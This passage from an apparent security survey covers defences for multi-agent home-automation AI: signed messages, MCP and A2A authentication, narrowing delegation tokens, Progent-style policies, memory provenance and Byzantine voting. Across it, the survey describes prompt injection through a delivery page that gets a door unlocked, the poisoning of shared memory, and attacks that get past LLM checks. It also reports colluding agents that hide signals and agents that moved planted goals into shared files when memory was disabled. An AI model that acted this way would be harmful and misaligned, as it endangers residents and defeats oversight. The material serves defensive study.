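Segmentation closes a route that signed MQTT messages leave open. The gateway controls devices through Home Assistant's web interface, and those commands don't pass through the broker. An attacker who steals an access token for that interface could open the door without sending any MQTT message. With segmentation, the attacker would also need to reach the interface from an approved machine. The owner can also limit broker connections to the machines that need them, so that a compromised camera couldn't flood the broker with messages.

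Segmentation between machines doesn't protect against a malicious add-on on the gateway, because the add-on is already inside the permitted zone. The agent runtime should therefore run under its own user account or in a container, so that other programs on the gateway can't access the signing key. Segmentation also doesn't check whether the commands sent over a permitted connection are sensible.

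### What MCP and A2A require

Two open protocols offer standard ways to connect agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Home Assistant supports it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. The table compares the authentication rules in MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July, with those in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

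| Subject | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Optional; implementations that support it over HTTP should follow the specification | The server must authenticate every request under the requirements it declares |
| Credentials | An access token in every HTTP request | Any scheme that the server declares; the client obtains credentials separately |
| Credentials for another service | The server must reject them and must not pass them on | Depends on the scheme |
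| Permissions | The server decides which permissions an action needs | The implementer decides |
| Use over MQTT | Must follow established security practice for MQTT | Needs a custom binding, which the implementer defines |

A2A is stricter than MCP about authentication between agents. It requires encryption in production, and clients should verify the server's TLS certificate. MCP has more detailed rules about tokens, but an implementer can omit authorization entirely. For a tool that runs on the same machine and communicates through standard input and output, the agent should instead take credentials from its environment, where a malicious add-on running under the same user account on the gateway might be able to read them.

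MCP's token rules would not have prevented the DJI flaw, because the vacuum's token was valid for DJI's server. The flaw was that the server did not limit the token to one vacuum. The implementer of an MCP server still has to write the rule that limits what each token can access.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists two changes that matter for commands. The July version removed sessions, and clients should now give their name in every request. The client fills in this name itself, much like the sender field in Zhan and colleagues' messages, so the server should rely on the token to establish identity. Also, if a connection breaks before the response arrives, the client must resend the request with a new identifier, so the gateway might carry out the same command twice. Repeating "unlock" is harmless, but repeating "toggle the lock" could lock the door and immediately unlock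 it. The implementer should give each action its own identifier that stays the same across retries.

In A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a description of its skills, address and authentication requirements. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists support for verifying signatures on these cards, using a standard form of the data. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the signatures are optional. A signature also covers only the card, so it doesn't prove who wrote a later command. Neither protocol's authentication rules require a signature on each message, so a system with a broker or another intermediary still needs something like the signed envelope.

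More standards may follow. *AI-Auth* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft that is not yet a standard, describes how existing identity and authorization standards could apply to agents and is intended to identify where those standards fall short.

A2A also lets an agent pause a task and request authorization, and other agents can pass the request along until it reaches a person. The gateway could use this to ask the owner before opening the door. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY promotes its own identity system as part of the answer, but it is right about this gap. For example, if the owner approves one courier's visit, A2A doesn't specify whether the gateway may open the door again tomorrow.

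## Limiting what each agent may do and delegate

A valid signature on an unlock command identifies the agent that sent it, but doesn't establish whether that agent may open this door at this moment and for this reason. The usual solution is least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its current task requires, and only while the task lasts.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that permissions determine how much damage a prompt injection can do. Planted text cannot make an agent email the family's documents to a stranger if the agent cannot send email. Liu and colleagues also apply least privilege to models, and recommend using the least capable model that can handle each request well enough. That saves memory and power, but a weaker model can be easier to fool, as Wang and Mannby found with forged records, so cutting permissions is the safer way to apply least privilege.

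### One door policy in three forms

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, such as "door operator", and assigns agents to roles. The gateway agent needs this role because it sometimes opens the door, but it then has the permission all the time, even at three in the morning or when the owner is only asking about the weather. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) gives a travel-booking example in which the token that lets an agent check flights also lets it buy a ticket on the company card.

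Attribute-based access control adds conditions to a permission, such as the time or the state of the device. A single-task token, also called a capability token, is a signed permission for one piece of work. For example, an owner could use one to let an agent open the door once this afternoon for a courier.

| Form | The policy | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Door operators may unlock the front door. The gateway agent is a door operator. | Any opening, at any hour, for any reason |
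| Attributes | The gateway agent may unlock the front door between 14:00 and 16:00 if its software is approved and a delivery is due. | A second opening during those two hours, or an opening for somebody else |
| Single-task token | The holder of the gateway agent's key may unlock the front door once before 16:00, for parcel 7731. | One opening for the wrong visitor, if someone misleads the agent |

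A designer can combine roles, attributes and tokens. Roles can limit which agents may ever request a token, and attributes can determine whether the policy engine issues one at the time of the request. In *AgentCap* (2026), the policy engine signs a token whose fields include the agent, action, resource, declared intent, expiry time and number of permitted calls. Anyone with the engine's public key can verify the token without contacting the engine. The enforcement point must still check whether the token has been revoked and how many calls remain. The remaining count can't be stored in the token, because an agent could present an unused copy.

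### Permissions that are dangerous together

Access rules based on roles or attributes usually apply to each request separately. Without breaking any rule, an agent that may read the calendar and send messages outside the house can tell a burglar when the family will be away. Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, records what the agents have done in a session and blocks prohibited combinations of actions.

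To test the design, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model followed an injected instruction. The rate of data theft on the AgentDojo tasks fell from 75–100% to zero. The design also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in another benchmark, InjecAgent. A check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an idle machine. However, the design reduced completion of ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

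The figure of zero depends on someone having listed every dangerous combination. The threat model also excludes attacks that span sessions. For example, a planted request that sat in the shared calendar for a week would be checked against an empty record.

### How authority leaks along a chain

Delegation means that one agent passes a task to another, with some of the authority needed to do it. Each handoff can be valid while something important goes missing:

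- The origin is lost when the orchestrating agent summarises a message from the phone agent. The gateway then receives an order from the orchestrating agent, whoever first asked for it.
- The purpose is lost if the owner agrees to let a courier in and the orchestrating agent later uses the same permission for a man who says he has come to read the meter.
- The limit is lost when the owner says "once, before four" and the handoff says "you can open the front door".

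Security engineers call the result a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Yang and colleagues point out that the danger depends both on which agents an attacker can contact and on the authority the attacker can reach through them. For example, an attacker could reach the lock through the phone agent in the house, even though that agent can't operate the lock itself.

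OAuth 2.0, the framework many apps use to ask for access to your account, has a partial remedy called token exchange. The agent trades the user's token for a new one that names both the user and the agent. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes how each further agent adds another level to this record. This preserves the origin of a request, but doesn't by itself reduce what the next agent may do. Niyikiza adds that token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server at every handoff, and that the names of earlier agents don't affect the access decision. *HDP* (2026) proposes a more detailed signed record of human authorisation, but also leaves enforcement to other systems.

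### A chain that can only narrow

Niyikiza's draft proposes tokens that an agent can narrow by itself and pass on. Suppose the owner approves a courier's visit on a screen that the agents can't operate. The policy engine issues a token to the phone agent, which derives one for the orchestrating agent. When the courier arrives at 14:05, the orchestrating agent derives one for the gateway agent. The house values below are invented, but they follow the draft's rules.

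| | Phone agent | Orchestrating agent | Gateway agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the token | Policy engine | Phone agent | Orchestrating agent |
| What the holder may do with it | Delegate | Delegate | Act |
| Actions | Unlock a door; switch on the hall light | Unlock a door | Unlock a door |
| Which door | Front or garage | Front | Front |
| How long it stays unlocked | Up to 60 seconds | Up to 30 seconds | Up to 20 seconds |
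| Expiry | 16:00 | 15:00 | 14:10 |
| Depth in the chain | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

If *C*(*T*) is the set of commands that a token *T* permits, including their arguments, then

*C*(*T*₂) ⊆ *C*(*T*₁) ⊆ *C*(*T*₀),

where *T*₀ is the phone agent's token and *T*₂ the gateway agent's. If planted text persuades the orchestrating agent to open the garage, it can't make a valid token for that, because its own token covers only the front door. The gateway agent can't delegate further because its token is already at the maximum depth.

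The enforcement point should be a separate program on the gateway, outside the agent's control. Before the lock moves, it has to verify the following:

1. The policy engine signed the first token.
2. The holder of each token signed the next one, and the next one contains a hash of its parent. Without the hash, an attacker could substitute a more generous parent.
3. The depth rises by exactly one at each step and stays within the limit.
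4. No token lasts longer than its parent, and none has expired.
5. Each token permits only actions that its parent permits, with limits at least as strict.
6. The command fits the last token. "Unlock the front door for 20 seconds" passes. A command with an extra argument, such as "and turn off the alarm", fails because the token doesn't mention it.
7. The gateway agent has just signed this exact command with the key named in its token, and the enforcement point hasn't accepted the same signed request before.

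The first six checks need only the policy engine's public key, an accurate clock and the tokens, so they work without a network connection. The seventh needs a record of recent requests, which Niyikiza's draft requires for any action that would cause harm if repeated.

The draft's tokens don't limit how many times they can be used, so the gateway agent could sign several fresh unlock commands before 14:10, and all of them would pass. *AgentCap* sets a call limit, and a delegated token may not have a higher limit than its parent. But an agent allowed one opening could still give one-use tokens to two other agents, so the enforcement point should count every opening against the first token in the chain.

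The security of the chain also depends on how the first token was written. In the delivery-page attack, the owner asked only when her parcel would arrive, so the policy engine would not issue permission to unlock anything and the attack would fail. But if a model wrote the first token after reading the delivery page, the chain could carry the stranger's request and all its signatures would still be valid. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the user sign the delegation herself, and *SentinelAgent* (2026) requires every chain to begin with a human user.

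### Tying a token to what the owner wanted

A narrow token can still serve the wrong purpose. *AIP* (2026) requires each agent to state the purpose of a delegation in the token, which helps an auditor, but a misled agent can state a plausible purpose. Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, ties the token to a workflow that somebody has approved in advance:

1. The developer registers each agent's instructions, tools and settings with an authorisation server, along with the permitted workflows.
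2. When an agent wants to call a service, a small library in the same process calculates a hash of the agent's instructions, tools and settings. It sends the hash to the server with the current workflow step and the chain of agents that led to it.
3. The server compares these with its records. If they match, it issues a token for that agent and that step.
4. The agent signs the request with its own key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

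A workflow for finding a delivery time would have no step that opens a door, so the server would refuse a token for one.

The evidence for this design is thin. Goswami built a prototype in which four agents find and patch vulnerable software, and reports that it blocked all the threat requests with less than 2 milliseconds of overhead. The paper leaves the full results to a later publication. The hash also offers limited protection, because it covers the template of an agent's instructions but not the text that the program inserts while running. Goswami acknowledges that legitimate insertions are difficult to distinguish from injections.

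Because "intent" here means a registered workflow, the approach also has a practical problem in homes. It suits a factory that repeats the same twenty procedures, but a household asks for something new every day, and someone would have to register each new kind of request.

In Muruaga's design, the person who starts a session, not the model, declares the goal, the permitted resources and actions, and any outright prohibitions. When actions were checked against this declaration, the success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. For attacks that manipulate data or settings, it fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Muruaga warns that broad action categories make it easier for an attack to resemble the declared task. "Operate devices", for example, would cover both the hall light and the lock.

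### Standards, drafts and proposals

Few of these formats are standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone renews it. Niyikiza's draft names the IETF's OAuth working group on its front page and lists "Standards Track" as its intended status, but neither means that the group has adopted it. Adopted drafts normally have file names that begin with "draft-ietf", while this one's begins with the author's name. The same is true of *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), the Internet-Draft version of Agentic JWT. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), which would require every delegation to reduce permissions, is described as a standard extension but is a proposal in a research paper.

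SPIFFE is more established. This open specification gives each running program a name, such as "spiffe://house.example/gateway-agent", and a short-lived certificate or token to prove it. *InterSAGE* (2026) lists SPIFFE and OAuth among the existing building blocks for agent identity. Uzua (2026), in *AgentID Protocol*, objects that SPIFFE authenticates services to one another but doesn't record who is accountable for an agent or how authority was delegated. In the house, SPIFFE could supply the names and keys for the token chain, but the tokens would have to carry the permissions.

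The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, published a concept paper in 2026 on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists the paper and a summary of the comments it received. A concept paper proposes a project and asks for comments, so it sets no requirements for products. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the NIST project identifies the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as blocking adoption by companies.

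| Document | Status | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | IETF standards-track RFC, 2020 | A token that names the user and the agent |
| OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | IETF standards-track RFC, 2023 | Detailed permissions, such as one action on one resource |
| SPIFFE | Open specification from outside the IETF and NIST | Names and credentials for running programs |
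| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | IETF working group draft, 2026 | Access to one application through a login to another |
| Niyikiza's tokens | Individual draft of March 2026, with an expiry date of 17 September 2026 | Chains in which permissions can only narrow |
| Goswami's Secure Intent Protocol | Individual draft, second version of June 2026 | Tokens tied to a workflow step |
| Uzua's AgentID | Individual draft of March 2026 | Agent identity with an accountable owner |
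| NIST concept paper | Proposal for a project, 2026 | No requirements yet |

A designer who needs a stable solution today can combine the two RFCs with strict rules at the lock's enforcement point. Narrowing chains are worth building where one organisation controls all the agents, because that organisation can change the format later without needing anyone else's agreement.

### When an attacker redirects the work

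Tokens limit what each agent may do, but control-flow hijacking, as in the delivery-page attack, also changes which agents act and in what order. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Harold Triedman, Rishi Jha and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that text in a web page or file could lead an orchestrating agent to send harmful work to other agents. The attack succeeded even in cases where the individual agents would have refused a direct request.

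One defence uses a language model to check whether each handoff is related to the user's goal. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Jha, Triedman, Shmatikov and Wagle got past such checks with attacks that make a harmful step look necessary for the task. Their CFH-Hard tests use cases of this kind. In the house, the delivery page might say that the arrival date will appear only after the door sensor has been reset. A relevance checker could easily approve the reset.

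Their alternative, ControlValve, works out which agents may call which others for a given task and adds rules for each call. Ordinary code then blocks any call outside that plan. For a question about a parcel, the plan would connect the phone agent and the orchestrating agent but leave out the gateway. The false message about the sensor could still mislead a model, but any resulting call to the gateway would fail.

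This helps only if the plan is narrow. If the owner asks the agents to let the courier in, the plan has to include the gateway, and ControlValve can restrict that call only through its rules. The single-task token is useful here because it limits which door can be opened, when and for how long, even when the call is expected.

### Should a language model be the policy engine?

The best argument for letting a language model decide whether to allow a request is that fixed rules can't cover every situation. If a pipe bursts while the owner is on a plane, whether to let a plumber in depends on facts that nobody wrote into a policy. A model could consider the water sensor's readings, the plumber's booking and the owner's messages.

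There is a strong case against using a language model to decide which commands an agent may run. The model may answer the same request differently on different days, and an attacker can write text designed to sway its decision. Fixed rules are fast enough to run before every command, and in the tests in *Signed but Not Safe* they let through fewer violations under attack than a language model did.

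Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which GPT-4.1 scored only 27% on complex permission cases. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this score is a poor guide to current models. A designer would have to test the current model on the household's own rules, including conflicting ones. Even a very good score might not be enough. A model that judged 200 requests a day with 99% accuracy would still make two mistakes a day, and an attacker would try to control which requests it got wrong.

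In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the user's request and writes rules for the tools, such as "allow unlock if the door is the front door and the time is 20 seconds or less". Ordinary code then checks every tool call against these rules. Prohibitions take priority over permissions, and the code blocks any call that no rule allows.

Some tasks need new permissions along the way. If the owner says "do what's on my list", the system has to read the list before it can tell which tools the task requires. The model can then propose a new set of rules *P*′ to replace the old set *P*. A solver, which is a program that can prove statements about logical conditions, checks whether

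*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

where *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows. If so, the new rules only narrow the old ones and take effect automatically. Otherwise they need approval. A model that has read a malicious page can still propose a dangerous rule, but can't put it into effect unless the approver agrees.

With GPT-4o both acting as the agent and writing the rules, Progent cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark to 1.0%, compared with 39.9% for an undefended agent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same. Progent also stopped more than 95% of previously successful attacks on a system with one coordinating agent and six specialists. One set of rules covered that whole system, so the experiment didn't test narrowing permissions from one agent to the next.

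These tests approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver never blocked anything. The low attack rates therefore show mainly that GPT-4o wrote good rules. Freezing the first set of rules gave an attack success rate of 2.5% on AgentDojo. Refusing all expansions gave the best security of the automatic settings. Three kinds of adaptive attack raised the success rate only slightly, but earlier defences also looked strong until someone tried stronger attacks. A small local model might write looser rules than GPT-4o.

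Progent also doesn't cover harmful text that an agent sends without a tool, or harmful actions that fit the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's reliance on correct policies and warns that a malicious tool result might loosen them. The solver can detect this, but detection helps only if the approver then makes a good decision.

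For the lock, a model can safely be allowed to refuse access or ask the owner, because the fixed rules still apply if an attacker fools it. At worst, it keeps the owner out, so she needs another way in, such as a key. Letting the model grant access makes more sense for the hall light, where a mistake does little harm.

### Human approval before a fast command

An owner who is shown each command only as it runs cannot stop it in time. A command takes 117 milliseconds, while a person takes about twice that long to react to a flash of light and seconds to read a message. The enforcement point therefore has to hold each command until the owner answers, and refuse it if she doesn't.

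An instruction such as "always ask before opening the door" doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask. Muruaga points out that a model can ignore or override an instruction in its prompt, so the approval check has to be outside the model. Each approval should cover only one exact command. The approval screen should show the door, the duration and the origin of the request as the enforcement point recorded them, because a misled agent could write a falsely reassuring summary.

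A phone agent that can operate the screen may be able to press "approve" itself, so the owner should confirm with something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint or a press of a physical button.

No attacks succeeded against Progent when a person reviewed the rules, but Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer who would spot a malicious recipient. People get tired of approval requests and start accepting them without reading. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of rule changes needed approval. If the agents in a house proposed 100 changes a day, the owner would still get six requests, mostly for harmless changes, and that might be enough to make her careless about a harmful one.

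She can avoid many of these questions by approving narrow permissions in advance. In the morning, she might allow the front door to be opened once, for one courier, between two and four that afternoon. This gives her time to think, and the enforcement point can apply her limits without waiting for her. If the courier comes at five, the gateway has to request her approval again.

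## Protecting shared records and group decisions

Permissions limit what an agent may do, but they don't verify the information it acts on. An agent with a valid token for the front door can still open it to the wrong person if the shared calendar lists the wrong courier, or if the other agents have voted to let a stranger in. Because the agents share the calendar and the vote, both need protection beyond each agent's permissions.

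### How a false entry gets into a shared record

A shared record is stored information that more than one agent uses, such as a calendar, a task list or a searchable store of notes. Poisoning means getting a false or malicious entry into it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a design for agent memory, describes several ways to do this. A malicious agent can write the entry itself. An honest agent can save hostile text it has read, such as the planted request from the delivery page. An attacker can also have an agent write accurate entries for a long time before adding a false one, which the paper describes as the hardest attack to detect.

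*SuperLocalMemory* stores all notes on the user's machine and claims that this eliminates the risk of attacks through cloud memory. Local storage keeps remote agents from writing to the record, but a local agent can still save what it reads on an untrusted web page.

Poisoning works only if a malicious entry gets into the record and an agent later acts on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures the two steps separately, counting the second only for entries that got in. If 60% of attempts write an entry and half of those entries change an agent's behaviour, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. Either rate alone is a poor measure of the overall risk.

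Published success rates for memory poisoning are high, though some come from conditions that favour the attacker. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memory moved 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's goal. With clean memory, the same agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly. Entries that arrived through other agents or tools did more harm than entries from the user. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) examines an earlier attack whose developers claimed to insert over 95% of their malicious entries, but argues that they tested it largely in idealised settings.

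The design of the memory also affects how well it resists poisoning. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the memory program Mem0 accepted only about 61% of the poisoned entries, possibly because it uses a language model to condense each session into facts and loses some of the attacker's wording. But poison spread beyond the original entry in all five memory systems tested, so deleting that entry may not be enough to repair the record.

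A malicious member can exploit the way a group of agents learns from its successes. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies systems that save a record of each solved task and show every agent the three most similar records before the next discussion. The malicious member gets a false correction into one of these records. When a similar task comes up, that member claims the correction applies, and the other agents see support for the claim in their own history.

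### Leakage between people and tasks

If a guest asks a home assistant when the family will next be away, a search of the shared notes will find the answer unless something checks who is asking. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments with simulated users that traced leaks to this kind of search over pooled entries. Keeping separate stores, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owns the search results could each block the leak.

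Instructions can leak between agents in the same way. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested two simulated robots controlled by a single model call that contained both robots' observations. A small device might well do this to save computation. An instruction planted in one robot's observations affected the other robot in three of five runs in one series and all five in another. Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread, even though the robots still shared a task description and memory. Each robot remained vulnerable to text in its own observations.

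*GATEMEM* (2026) tests whether an assistant that serves several people can be useful and discreet at once. Its 91 long conversations, 23 of them set in households, contain 2,218 test questions. The score is

*U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*),

where *U* is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant answers properly, *A* the share of access tests it fails, and *F* the share of deletion tests it fails. An assistant with *U* = 0.9, *A* = 0.2 and *F* = 0.1 scores about 0.65. No system did well on all three measures, even though each assistant knew who was asking and received the relevant rules. Putting the whole history into the prompt often gave the best score, but it used many tokens, which suits edge hardware badly. Cheaper systems that searched for relevant entries still revealed private or deleted information.

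*AIM* (2026) applies the access rule in the search index, so a search on a guest's behalf can't return the family's private notes. This is better than relying on a model to withhold a secret it has already read, because ordinary code enforces the rule every time. The protection still depends on a person or model having marked the right notes as private.

### Rules for reading and writing

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes access control, which determines who can read or write an entry, from provenance, which records where the entry came from. It adds a further decision about which entries deserve to become lasting shared knowledge. In the house, the phone agent could write whatever it liked in its own notes, but an entry would reach the family calendar only after the orchestrating agent or the owner accepted it. A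 possible set of rules is:

| Record | Who may read it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's private notes | Phone agent, when it serves the owner | Phone agent, when it serves the owner |
| Family calendar | All three agents, but not on a guest's behalf | Orchestrating agent; the others may suggest entries |
| Instructions for guests | All agents and guests | Owner |
| Door log | Owner and orchestrating agent | Only the lock's enforcement point, which adds entries and never edits them |

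The rules have to cover every file that agents can write to. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* also describes agents that stored harmful goals, given to them by researchers, for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents used shared files instead.

A provenance label should record the writer, the source, the time and the task, and a summary should inherit the labels of everything it summarises. The gateway can then treat a calendar entry from the delivery page as information about a parcel, but not as permission to open the door. *MAP-Graph* (2026) combines such labels with permission checks, a trust score based on an entry's ancestry, and another check just before an agent acts. Its developers point out that this is "not automatic truth maintenance", since the gateway can use the label to identify the entry's source but not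 to confirm that a courier is coming.

### Two tested designs

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, give each user a private store and add a shared one. Each entry *m* has a permanent list of the agents *A*(*m*) that contributed to it and the resources *R*(*m*) that they used. When agent *a* serves user *u* at time *t*, it can retrieve the entry only if

*A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*).

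An agent can retrieve an entry for a user only if the user currently has access to every agent that helped write it and the retrieving agent currently has access to every resource the entry is based on. Suppose the orchestrating agent used the calendar to write "the family is away until Sunday", and a guest may speak only to the gateway agent. The guest can't retrieve the note, because the guest has no access to the orchestrating agent. If the owner later withdraws the gateway's access to the calendar, the gateway also loses access to older notes based on it.

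In a test with five users and six specialist agents, sharing memory reduced calls to outside resources by up to 61% when half of the questions overlapped, while accuracy stayed above 90%. Shared memory can therefore remain useful under access rules. But the experiments included no attacker, and the system relied on a language model to remove sensitive details before storing an entry. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that such models can occasionally breach the policy. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) overlooks this earlier work when it calls access lists for natural-language records "a natural but unexplored solution".

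*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) did include an attacker. Its design assigns security levels to agents and information, checks the claimed sender of each message, and stores valid messages by level. Suspicious or irrelevant messages go into a separate "junk" store, which a language model reviews periodically. The tests involved six agents and one attacker over 50 turns. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed in tests using invented personal information about people and their relationships.

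| Attack | With AgentSafe, turn 5 | With AgentSafe, turn 50 | Without it, turn 5 | Without it, turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information through agents' relationships | 80.67 | 55.20 | 34.24 | 27.85 |
| Confusing agents about authorisation | 85.93 | 82.50 | 50.32 | 55.00 |
| Inserting misleading information | 96.88 | 88.51 | 26.88 | 14.38 |
| Manipulating identities | 77.48 | 45.83 | 30.91 | 23.13 |

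AgentSafe helped against every attack, but the abstract's claim of defence rates above 80% held for only two of the four attacks at turn 50. A household system runs for months, so the decline over time matters more than the good early results. AgentSafe did worst against false identities, which it detects partly with a language model. Signed messages are a better defence against them. Mao and colleagues used simulated data and acknowledge that they haven't tested AgentSafe in a real deployment.

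Secrecy and accuracy can require opposite rules. AgentSafe lets an agent send messages only to agents at its own level or below. This would stop the phone agent from passing a stranger's request up to a more privileged orchestrating agent, but it would also block every useful report to that agent. A secrecy rule, by contrast, lets a highly privileged agent read everything, including notes that a poorly protected agent copied from the web. A designer should therefore label each entry separately for secrecy and reliability, and let the gateway read unreliable notes but not act on them.

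### Copies that drift apart

Shared records can also become inconsistent without an attacker. Zhan and colleagues found that their agents pasted full task descriptions into messages instead of referring to one shared file. Each agent then changed its own copy, and the copies diverged within minutes without anyone receiving a warning. In one case, an agent took part in an experiment over MQTT while its Telegram session contained no information about it. In the house, one agent could have a note that the courier's visit was cancelled while another still had permission to let him in.

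The researchers added a fifth machine, an Intel NUC11 that runs an observing agent called Dewey. Dewey reads copies of the agents' messages and records tasks, device changes, conflicts and recoveries in Git, a version-control program. It has no device credentials and sends no commands, so an attacker who misleads it can falsify the record but can't use Dewey to operate the lock.

Git gives every saved version an identifier calculated from its content and history. Before planning, an agent notes the identifier of the version it read. If a newer version exists when the agent is ready to act, it reads the record again. If two agents have changed the same passage, Git reports a conflict instead of silently keeping one version.

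Zhan and colleagues describe this as an operational fix and report no measurement of how well it worked. Git also compares text, so it won't detect that "courier cancelled" in one file contradicts "let the courier in" in another. Dewey receives only mirrored messages, so it misses any that bypass the mirror topic, and it could record the wrong sender if messages are unsigned. The record also shouldn't replace a direct check of the equipment, so the gateway should query the lock's state before acting. *AIM* reports that no existing benchmark tests whether agents' memory stays correct when several of them update it at once.

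### How many dishonest agents a group can tolerate

Suppose seven agents in an apartment building, each with a different owner, decide together whether to admit a visitor. A Byzantine agent can tell some of the others "admit" and the rest "refuse". A classical result, which *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) traces to papers by Pease and colleagues (1980) and Lamport and colleagues (1982), is that *n* agents can tolerate *f* Byzantine members only if

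*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Seven agents therefore tolerate two Byzantine members. To tolerate three, the building would need ten agents.

On a network where messages can arrive late, an honest agent can't wait for all *n* votes, because the *f* Byzantine agents might never reply. It has to decide after *n* − *f* votes. Two honest agents may hear from different groups, which share at least *n* − 2*f* members. If all the shared members could be Byzantine, they could send different votes to the two honest agents and lead them to opposite decisions. The overlap must therefore contain more than *f* agents, so *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*. With seven agents, two of them Byzantine, each honest agent waits for five votes, and any two sets of five share at least three agents, at least one of whom is honest. If three of the seven are Byzantine, each honest agent waits for four votes, and two sets of four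 may share only one agent, which could be Byzantine.

The result assumes that honest agents follow the protocol and that everyone knows who the members are. If one attacker can register twenty agents, the number of faulty agents, *f*, has no limit. Lamport and colleagues showed that signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 requirement when messages always arrive within a known time. That timing assumption is risky at the edge, where a phone can become unreachable for 35.7 seconds.

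The protocol also guarantees only that the honest agents reach the same decision. If they have all read the same false calendar entry, they can agree to let a burglar in.

The example house has only three agents, so by this rule it can't tolerate one Byzantine member. But it already has a component that everyone must trust, the enforcement point at the lock. If each agent sends it one signed vote, no agent can show different votes to different peers. A majority vote among seven agents could then be correct despite three dishonest votes, provided all four honest agents voted correctly. Byzantine protocols are more useful when the agents have different owners who don't trust anyone to count the votes.

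### Agents that fail together

Voting reduces errors only to the extent that the agents make them separately. Suppose each of seven agents has a probability of 0.2 of believing a false delivery notice. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least four believe it is

Σₖ₌₄⁷ C(7, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.033,

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from seven. The majority is wrong about 3.3% of the time. If the agents always fail together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the other six votes add nothing.

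Real groups are probably in between. If the seven agents are all right or all wrong together in a tenth of cases and err independently in the rest, the error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.3%, or about 5%, an increase of about half over full independence. Under the Byzantine rule, a single message that exploits a flaw in a shared model can raise the number of faulty agents from zero to seven.

Requiring unanimous approval helps against independent errors. For the three agents in the house, it reduces the risk from 10.4% with a majority vote to 0.8%. It doesn't help if the agents all fail together, and it lets any one agent keep the owner outside.

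Besides a shared model or prompt, Yang and colleagues name shared search tools and poisoned sources as causes of dependence among agents. The agents in Zhan and colleagues' house use models from three companies, which should help, but the agents might still all read the same calendar. Edge hardware makes model diversity difficult, since a small gateway may have room for only one local model. Giving the agents different evidence could help more than adding another copy of that model. For example, one agent could check the booking with the delivery company while another examines the doorbell camera.

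Dishonest agents can also deliberately make their votes dependent on each other. Yang and colleagues describe two compromised agents that hide a signal in a harmless-looking message that follows the protocol. A filter that checks each message separately can't establish that the agents' votes are independent. Yang and colleagues also cite research in which individually true reports led a group to a false conclusion. For example, "the company has confirmed a delivery today" and "a man with a parcel is at the door" can both be true even if the man isn't the courier.

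### What happens when language models vote and debate

Luo and colleagues make the usual argument that combining answers from models with different training can cancel some of their mistakes, because the models have different strengths and make different mistakes. Some systems also give more weight to answers stated with more confidence. This weighting may improve accuracy in ordinary use, but it is a weak defence against a malicious agent, which can claim to be certain.

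Some models struggle to reach agreement even when every agent is honest. *Can AI Agents Agree?* tested whether groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents could settle on a number in which none had a stake. Groups using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a valid agreement more often than those using the 8-billion-parameter version. Bigger groups agreed more slowly and less often. Warning agents that some members might be malicious made agreement harder even when none were. A single Byzantine agent caused agreement to collapse.

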